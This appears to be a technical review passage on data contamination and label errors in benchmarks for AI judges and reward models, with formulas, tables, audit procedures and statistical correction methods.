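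Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. This is plausible, because the training data shared prompts with the benchmark but not its responses or labels. Another reward model, ArmoRM, had scored Llama's answers to each Magpie prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring were used as the preferred and rejected answers. ArmoRM scored only 76.8% on Chat Hard, so training on its preferences could teach a judge to prefer the wrong answers to those prompts. However, a manual inspection found no obvious differences between the flagged prompts and the others, and Liu and colleagues left a closer study of the pairs to future work.

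The gains could also come from the training procedure. Liu and colleagues kept the same settings but added early stopping, which ends training based on results on a small validation set. They report only one score per model, which makes it hard to tell how much scores vary between training runs. Incomplete cleaning is a less likely explanation, because removing every pair with a matched prompt gave nearly identical results.

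Both versions may also have some exposure to the prompts through the models they were trained from. The 8B model started as Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the model suspected of having trained on the prompts. Cleaning the preference data would not remove anything Llama 3.1 8B had already learned.

The comparison with Preference 700K also suggests that training on the benchmark's prompts does little to raise a reward model's score. That dataset matched more RewardBench prompts than the Skywork data did, yet the same two base models scored only 86.9% and 88.1% after training on it. On Chat Hard, they trailed the original Skywork models by about 20 points. The datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the overlap, but overlapping prompts alone don't produce a high score.

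None of these comparisons measures how training on the labels affects a judge. A developer could test this by training two copies of a judge on the same data, except that one copy also gets half of LLMBar's labelled items, and then comparing the copies on both halves.

### What word matching misses

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of test items as contamination too. A blog post that explains why one LLMBar output is a trap could reveal the label in different words. Matching test items against training data also requires access to that data, which most companies keep secret. Without that access, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) couldn't rule out contamination for Jev, a closed model that can score text against a rubric, and had to look for indirect signs.

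*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a fall in performance on material published after a model's training data end as temporal evidence of contamination. LLMBar has been public since 2023, so all its items predate the end of a current model's training data, and testers can't make this comparison within the benchmark. They would have to write new items and make sure they were as difficult as the old ones.

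Another way to detect contamination is to hide part of an item and ask the model to supply it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites an experiment in which some commercial models could guess the hidden wrong options in multiple-choice questions. A tester could show a judge the instruction and the better output from an LLMBar item and ask for the worse output. An exact reproduction of a long output would be strong evidence that the judge had seen the item, but a failure would be only weak evidence that it had not, because a model may have memorized which output is labeled better without memorizing the text. According to a review of 55 studies cited in the same paper, no detection method is consistently reliable.

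Training data can also copy a benchmark's method without sharing its text. About a tenth of the first Skywork collection came from OffsetBias, a dataset whose rejected responses look well formed but contain specific errors, much like the worse outputs in LLMBar. Training on such pairs should improve a judge's LLMBar score even if its training data contains no LLMBar items.

Results on *RewardBench 2* suggest how far that kind of training carries over. Its Focus subset follows LLMBar's method, using slightly altered prompts to generate answers that miss the original request. In controlled training runs, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found the Skywork data particularly helpful on Focus and on safety. The original 27B Skywork model scored 93.2% on Focus, compared with 80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a subset that tests precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", the Skywork model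 scored 40.3% and Gemini 61.9%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The Focus items are new, so the Skywork model can't have memorised them. It seems to have learned a real skill, spotting polished answers to the wrong question. But a high score on LLMBar may reflect that narrow skill, even though the stated criterion is following instructions in general. The two subsets differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't show how narrow the skill is.

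### New prompts in RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased messages that people had written to chatbots. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts against twenty common evaluations of language models and removed any that overlapped. This keeps a judge's score independent of the tests that developers later use on the models it helps to train. The check did not cover the judges' own training data, although the unreleased prompts are unlikely to appear there.

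Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The new benchmark is harder, so the drop doesn't show how much contamination had inflated the old scores. A judge must pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. If it prefers the right response to each of the three wrong ones 93% of the time, independently, it will pick the right one only about 80% of the time ($0.93^3$).

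General chat models also lost about as many points as specialised reward models. The scores below are from the 2025 Skywork paper.

| Judge | RewardBench (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, cleaned data | 94.3 | 75.3 | 19.0 |
| Skywork 8B, cleaned data | 93.1 | 71.8 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 64.9 | 21.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 64.7 | 19.5 |

If memorised items had greatly inflated the reward models' scores, those scores would probably have fallen more than the chat models' scores did. The chat models may also have seen RewardBench, so the comparison can't rule out contamination, but greater difficulty is a simpler explanation for most of the drop.

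Malik and colleagues did find that scores on the two benchmarks were less closely related for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves, which they interpret as possible "metric capture" by the first version. Developers may have kept whichever data and settings raised their RewardBench score. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a judge that all have a true accuracy of 90% on items like those in Chat Hard. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 92.6% on the 456 items by luck alone. Real versions share many errors, so the gain would be smaller, but it can occur even if no test item appears in the training data.

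Other evidence suggests that high RewardBench scores had become less informative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when developers used the reward models in training. The 2025 Skywork paper finds that, across 31 leading open reward models, scores on newer benchmarks did not consistently improve as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to above 90%. Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or very similar training data, so part of the apparent progress may have come from repeatedly refining one approach.

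### Remedies and their limits

New prompts are the most direct remedy, but they don't stay new once a benchmark is released. RewardBench 2 is public, and RubricBench has already reused some of its pairs. Yue and colleagues used 500 of its items to develop instructions for judges and tested those judges only on the remaining items, which is sound practice. But a later judge that builds on their instructions would be indirectly exposed to the 500.

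Some benchmark builders rely on existing data splits to limit contamination. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, call contamination a challenge for many reward-model benchmarks. They took their test items from the validation portions of two public datasets, which developers usually leave out of training, and excluded reward models known to have trained on similar data. These precautions work only if developers respect the split and disclose what data they trained on.

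A builder can also publish the prompts and responses but keep the labels private. This prevents a model from learning the labels from the benchmark files. It gives less protection when labelling is easy, since a developer could hire people to relabel LLMBar's 419 pairs. Repeated scoring can also reveal the labels, because a developer who changes one verdict and resubmits can see from the score which verdict was right. Outsiders can't check private labels for errors, though a builder could reduce this problem by giving independent auditors access to the labels or by publishing them when the benchmark is retired.

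Rewriting the items makes memorised wording less useful, but it can change the correct answer. In the original ankle item, response B advises seeing a doctor if the foot can't take weight. If a rewrite turned this into "if you can't put weight on the foot, the injury may be serious", the response would no longer clearly tell the reader when to see a doctor, and the label might be wrong. Annotators need to check rewritten pairs as carefully as new ones. A light paraphrase is more likely to preserve the label, but a judge may still recognise the item.

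Reversing the criterion changes the correct answer without changing the pair of responses. Under "prefer the response that does not tell the reader when to see a doctor", the correct choice on the ankle item is A, and a judge that repeats the memorised label gets it wrong. Suppose a judge repeats memorised labels on 15% of a benchmark's items and applies both versions of the criterion correctly to 80% of the others. It will score 83% on the original items and 68% on the reversed ones, a difference equal to the share it has memorised.

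The gap may also arise because a judge chooses the better answer by default, whatever the criterion, or because it handles negative wording poorly. A tester can estimate these effects by reversing the criterion on new pairs of the same kind. If the gap is 15 points on the old pairs and 5 on the new ones, prior exposure could account for about 10. Annotators must still label the reversed items, because some criteria have no clear opposite. For example, the opposite of "prefer the more accurate response" favours the response with more errors, and a judge trained to be helpful may not choose it even if it interpreted the instruction correctly.

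## How label errors change scores and how to measure them

On two-choice items, wrong labels pull a judge's score towards 50%. A judge that applies the criterion correctly loses the point whenever the label is wrong, and a judge that misapplies it can gain one. Let $a$ be the judge's true accuracy, meaning the share of items on which it picks the response that the criterion favours, and let $e$ be the share of wrong labels. If the judge's errors are independent of the label errors, its expected score is

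$$S = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

With 6% of labels wrong, the scores are:

| True accuracy (%) | Judge right, label right (%) | Judge wrong, label wrong (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.0 | 0.0 | 94.0 |
| 95 | 89.3 | 0.3 | 89.6 |
| 90 | 84.6 | 0.6 | 85.2 |
| 20 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 23.6 |

The gap between the 95% judge and the 90% judge shrinks from 5 points to 4.4, because each point of true accuracy adds only $1-2e = 0.88$ points to the score. A tester who runs both judges on the same items needs about 29% more items to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

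A tester who knows $e$ can recover the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{S-e}{1-2e}.$$

The result is sensitive to $e$. On RubricBench, the best judge matched 85.3% of the labels, and the human check gave an estimated mismatch rate of 8%, with a range of 4% to 15%. If every mismatch were a wrong label, the judge's true accuracy would be about 92%, with a range of 88% to 100%, which is too wide to show whether the judge has real trouble with the rubrics or almost none.

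The formula needs small changes for other scoring rules. When a judge picks the best of four responses, as in RewardBench 2, a mistaken judge matches a wrong label only if it picks the response wrongly labeled as best, so the second term falls to about a third of its size. Under both-order scoring, a judge that changes its verdict with the order gets no point whatever the label, so $1-a$ must count only the items on which the judge is wrong in both orders.

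### Undetermined items

An item with no single correct answer also costs a good judge points. Let $u$ be the share of such items, and suppose that each judge matches their labels half the time. The expected score becomes

$$S = a(1-e-u) + (1-a)e + \frac{u}{2},$$

where $a$ now covers only the items that have an answer. A perfect judge scores $1 - e - u/2$. With 6% wrong labels and 10% undetermined items, that is 89%, while a 95% judge scores 85.1% and a 90% judge 81.2%.

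A judge that scores well above 89% on such a benchmark has probably matched some labels for reasons other than the criterion. It may interpret vague criteria the same way the labeller does, or it may have memorised the answers.

### When a judge shares the labeller's errors

The formulas above fail when a judge repeats the labeller's mistakes, which happens often, especially if a model related to the judge made the labels. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, ten of them with wrong labels. Judge X's errors are independent of the label errors, while Judge Y tends to misread the criterion in the same way the labeller did.

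| | Items | X picks the better response | Y picks the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label right | 90 | 81 | 82 |
| Label wrong | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| True accuracy | 100 | 90 | 84 |
| Score against the labels | 100 | 82 | 90 |

X is the better judge by six points, but Y scores eight points higher on the benchmark. Correcting both scores with $e = 10\%$ gives 90% for X, which is right, and 100% for Y, which is 16 points too high. No correction that uses $e$ alone can restore the order, because it applies the same formula to both scores and a higher score always gives a higher estimate.

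The missing quantity is $w$, the share of mislabelled items on which a judge picks the truly better response. With it, the relation is exact:

$$a = S + e(2w-1).$$

Since $w$ lies between 0 and 1, true accuracy can differ from the score by at most $e$. A lead of more than $2e$ is therefore safe, but a smaller one could reverse in the worst case. With 6% wrong labels, this threshold is 12 points.

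Real judges rarely differ that much from one another. *SALUS* (2026) examines benchmarks in which models turn questions into database queries, and estimates that 37% of the tasks in one of them, BIRD, still contain annotation errors. Even so, it estimates that only score gaps below about 5 points are too small to rank models, a threshold far below the worst case.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that correcting label errors reversed the ranking of two judges. They compared Jev, a cheap judge that returns a verdict without any reasoning, with GPT-6 on 240 answers from HaluEval, where the judge must decide whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. By the stored labels, Jev made 30 errors and GPT-6 made 32. A human adjudicator who saw neither the labels nor the verdicts then reviewed every answer on which either judge had contradicted the stored label. The adjudicator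 rejected 24 of the 26 labels that both judges had contradicted. On the ten answers where the judges disagreed, GPT-6 matched the stored label four times and the adjudicator's decision eight times. After these corrections, Jev had ten errors and GPT-6 had four. The size of GPT-6's lead is uncertain because the counts are small. Scoring against the stored labels had understated both judges' accuracy, by about 8 percentage points for Jev and 12 for GPT-6.

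Some judges match wrong labels unusually often. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, agreed with 78% of the labels they identified as wrong on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. On a benchmark with 5% wrong labels, that difference alone would raise the model's score by two percentage points. The cause may be contamination, or training and model selection that favoured these benchmarks.

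### How to audit the labels

To estimate $e$ and $u$, someone has to relabel a sample. A sound audit would run as follows.

1. Draw the items at random from the finished benchmark, with a separate random draw for each criterion.
2. Show the readers the criterion, the prompt and the responses in random order. Hide the stored label and every judge's verdict, so that neither anchors the readers.
3. Let each reader answer A, B or "not settled", with a short reason. "Not settled" means that a competent person could defend either answer.
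4. Use at least three readers who work separately and did not help to build the benchmark.
5. Where they disagree, have another person adjudicate with outside evidence, such as the result of running the code. This person shouldn't see the stored label either.
6. Compare the adjudicated verdicts with the stored labels, and report the wrong and undetermined items for each criterion.

The type of fault matters as well as the number of faults. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), a language model reviewed 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and human experts inspected its findings. About 30 questions were invalid. Of these, about one had a wrong answer key, one was ambiguous, and the other 28 were the fault of the automatic grader. An auditor who reported "30% bad items" would have made the answer keys seem far worse than they were. The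 same problem arises in judge benchmarks when a judge gives the right verdict in a format that the scoring script can't read.

Suppose the audit covers 200 items and finds 12 wrong labels. The estimated label error rate $e$ is then 6%, with a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 10.2%. By the independent-error formula, a judge that scores 85.2% would have a true accuracy of 90%, but anything from 88% to 94% would fit the interval. Finding 48 wrong labels in 800 items would narrow the interval for $e$ to between 4.6% and 7.9%. Small benchmarks are easier to audit because a sample of the same size covers more of the benchmark. If the 200 items came from LLMBar's 419, the interval would shrink to about 4% to 9%.

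Estimating the error rate for each criterion requires a larger sample. If 200 items are split equally among ten criteria, each criterion has 20, and finding no errors among 20 items is still compatible with an error rate of about 16%.

The auditors will also make mistakes, and these matter most when the labels are good. If 3% of labels are wrong, and the auditors miss a fifth of those but wrongly overturn 2% of the correct ones, they will report an error rate of 4.3%. The builder can estimate how often auditors make each kind of mistake by adding some items with known answers.

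For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety in AI agents, five of the authors reviewed all 1,000 items and changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on five (0.5%). This rate has no sampling error because they reviewed every item. But they had built the benchmark and were checking whether each record supported its label, so the rate is not directly comparable with the result of an audit by outsiders who can't see the labels.

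### Auditing only the items that judges miss

A random audit mostly rechecks correct labels. Auditors can find errors much faster by rechecking the items on which strong judges contradict the label, because wrong labels are concentrated there. In the example with judges X and Y, nine of the 18 labels that X contradicts are wrong.

The benchmark's error rate is 10%, not that 50%. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that a checking model confirmed 238 wrong labels among about 1,000 cybersecurity questions flagged by other models' disagreement. Two people then reviewed 50 of the checking model's decisions and confirmed 46. The paper rightly does not apply the 23.8% to the benchmarks as a whole. Confirmed errors can still give a minimum error rate for a full dataset. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), experts relabelled examples on which language models contradicted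 the stored label, and the paper uses the results to estimate this minimum for each dataset.

Selective checking may have favoured GPT-5.6-Sol in the audit of Humanity's Last Exam. Rechecking only one judge's misses can raise that judge's score but not lower it, because nobody rechecks the points it earned by matching a wrong label. Judges X and Y show how large the effect can be. Suppose both match the wrong label on the one mislabelled item that X gets wrong. If the auditor rechecks only Y's ten misses, they find two wrong labels, and the corrected scores are 92 for Y and 84 for X. If they recheck only X's 18 misses, they find nine wrong labels, and the corrected scores are 85 for Y and 91 for X.

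To rank two judges, an auditor can recheck only the items on which they disagree. When both judges pick the same response, they get the same score for that item, so an error in its label can't change the difference between them. In Li and colleagues' check of 400 RewardBench pairs, Jev and GPT-6 disagreed on only 29. The adjudicator sided with GPT-6 on 17, with Jev on five and with neither on seven, which puts GPT-6 three points ahead. Both judges had scored 92.5% on the stored labels of a larger sample of 1,500 pairs. Adding a third judge would require further checks wherever it disagreed with either of them.

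Builders could also save effort by calculating the share of wrong labels from what they know about the filter. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) does this for image benchmarks that keep only the images some model gets wrong. The calculated share differed from the measured share by 0.1 points on one published benchmark and by 36.3 on another, so the paper advises recalibrating the calculation on a labelled sample for each new source of images.

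### What relabelling studies have found

Land and Bikel carried out the broadest audit so far of benchmarks for AI judges. They ran 114 models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and three sets of science and mathematics questions. For each item, they fitted a curve from item response theory, a method that educational testers use to relate a person's ability to their chance of answering correctly:

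$$P(\text{match}) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(s(\theta - b)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the item's difficulty, $s$ the steepness of the curve and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. $c$ is the chance that a very weak model matches the stored label, and $d$ is the chance that a very strong model does. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with $d=1$ and once with $d=0$, and flagged the item if the second curve fitted better. If the ankle item had the wrong label, weak models might match it half the time and the strongest ones almost never.

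This flagged 874 of 19,164 items. After reading other models' arguments for each side, GPT-5.4 classed 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the others as mislabelled or subjective. Those rates imply about 1,260 such items, or 6.6% of the total, with over 40% of them unflagged. The flags are therefore useful for choosing which items to review, but the number of flags is a poor estimate of how many items are mislabelled or subjective.

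Flag rates differed widely between subsets.

| Subset | Source of the labels | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Reasoning | Unit tests and human-checked mathematics | Under 1% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | Mostly LLMBar | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | Two language models that agreed | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Checking scripts, then manual review | 21% |
| RM-Bench, Chat, hard | Errors inserted into the rejected answer | 32% |
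| JudgeBench, Knowledge | Answer keys from an earlier benchmark | 14% |
| JudgeBench, Coding | Unit tests | 3% |

Using a stricter threshold, Land and Bikel flagged 4.0% to 6.7% of the items in each part of LLMBar and reviewed them by hand. The instruction in one flagged item asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface and how to prevent it. The gold response offers advice such as using a smooth surface and the right temperature. The other response, which someone had written for a similar instruction, explains how to use glue, a warmer surface and slower printing. It answers the question better, although LLMBar's method had marked it as off-topic. In another item, both responses are reasonable slogans for an environmental charity, so the criterion of following the instruction doesn't determine which is better.

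The models in this audit judged which response was better overall, so a flagged label may still be correct under a narrower criterion. In the hard chat pairs of RM-Bench, the gold response is often too short to be useful. One prompt asks how to make escargot, and the gold response summarises the dish in one sentence while the other gives the whole recipe. Anyone judging helpfulness would reject that label, but it could be correct under a criterion that covers only factual errors. A builder who reuses these pairs needs to relabel them for the new criterion.

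Another reason for caution is that GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, though leaving it out barely changed the ranking of suspicious items. A mistake that most strong models share would still look like a wrong label. The method flagged 4% of GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-checked science questions whose labels Land and Bikel treated as correct. They suggest that on the flagged questions, weak models guess while stronger ones settle on the same plausible wrong answer.

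An earlier check of RewardBench, reported in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), had a much more favourable result. Three doctoral students in natural language processing labelled each of 50 items that the study's ten best reward models had most often missed, and their majority verdict matched 98% of the stored labels. The two results are compatible, because those reward models had at most about ten billion parameters and trained on one small dataset. They probably missed many items that were difficult but correctly labelled, whereas Land and Bikel looked for items that models miss more often as they become more capable. It is unclear from the paper's description whether the students could see the stored labels.

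In Li and colleagues' audit of JudgeBench, a human adjudicator working blind sided with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 disputed pairs and with Jev on one, and could not decide on the other 11. GPT-6 led Jev by 14.6 points under the stored labels and by 16.0 after adjudication, so wrong labels explain none of Jev's weakness on this benchmark. However, the audit relied on one adjudicator and, apart from 20 control items, left out the items on which both judges had matched the stored label.

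### Labels checked by code

For some criteria, a script can assign the label. A word count settles "prefer the response with fewer words", and unit tests can show that one program runs correctly and another doesn't. These labels are easy to recheck and don't depend on anyone's taste. The low flag rates for RewardBench's reasoning items and JudgeBench's coding items suggest that scripted labeling works well when the script measures what the criterion specifies.

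A script can also measure something slightly different from the criterion. For the criterion about when to see a doctor, a search for the word "doctor" would accept a response that says "you won't need a doctor". RewardBench 2's precise-instruction items had the second-highest flag rate in the table, even though people had reviewed the scripts' results. One item requires at least ten palindromes of five letters or more. The gold response has seven and one of its rivals has eight, so both fail. GPT-5.4 still endorsed the label, apparently because it relied on other models' miscounts. A correct script would have caught the error.

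Unit tests have gaps too. One RewardBench item asks for a function that rounds an average to the nearest integer, but the gold program always rounds down. The tests didn't catch this, so the correct program is labeled the loser. In JudgeBench, one program lost because it needed a library that the test environment lacked, although its method was faster than the winner's.

Code can also apply a correct rule to bad inputs. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes faults in a benchmark of medical calculations. GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin when extracting one patient's data, a script counted part of a coma score twice, and one question applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

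Rerunning the script that produced the labels will reproduce its errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which models apply written policies, identifies several faults that the reference answers shared with the program used to check them. An auditor should write a second script from the criterion alone, compare the two sets of labels, and read the items where the labels differ.

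### Correcting scores statistically

The results of auditing part of a benchmark can be used to correct a judge's score on the whole benchmark. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for combining a small set of reliable labels with a large set of unreliable ones. The paper uses these methods to estimate how often a language model fails, but they also apply to a judge's accuracy if the benchmark's stored labels are treated as the unreliable set.

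The classical approach is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Let $t$ be the chance that a judge matches the stored label when it is truly right, and $f$ the chance when it is truly wrong. Then

$$a = \frac{S-f}{t-f}.$$

If the judge's errors are independent of the label errors, $t = 1-e$ and $f = e$, which gives the earlier formula. An auditor can instead estimate $t$ and $f$ for each judge. Judge Y was truly right on 84 items and matched the label on 82 of them, so $t$ is 97.6%. It was truly wrong on 16 and matched the label on eight, so $f$ is 50%. With these values, the formula corrects its score from 90% to 84%, which is its true accuracy. The same audited sample works for every judge, because the adjudicated answers stay the same.

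$f$ is hard to estimate for good judges because they are rarely wrong. If a judge is right on 90% of 200 audited items, the estimate of $f$ depends on only 20. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict $t$ and $f$ to ranges that the audited data make plausible, then find the values that best explain both sets of labels. This can introduce a small bias but makes the estimate more stable. In their experiments, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and a version that treats easy and hard items separately reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when reliable labels were scarce.

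Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating $t$ and $f$. The tester takes the judge's score on the whole benchmark and adds the average change per audited item from correcting the labels. Suppose a judge matches 90% of all labels, and an audit of 200 random items finds 12 wrong labels, nine of which the judge had matched. After correction, the judge loses nine matches and gains three, a net loss of 3 percentage points on the audited items, so the estimate is 87%. Its margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.7 if the tester used only the 200 audited items.

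All these methods treat the audited labels as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives a further correction for human labels with known error rates. This correction requires the human's errors to be independent of the judge's among items with the same correct label, which is doubtful if both prefer polished answers.

Without a trusted set, a tester can try to estimate each labeller's reliability from the votes. The Dawid–Skene method starts from the majority verdicts, calculates how often each labeller disagrees with them, gives more weight to the reliable labellers and repeats until the answers stop changing. It assumes independent errors, so it treats labellers who share a mistake as reliable. Kohli tested it on his panel of nine AI judges. On the main dataset, the majority was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates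 would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, Dawid–Skene and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.
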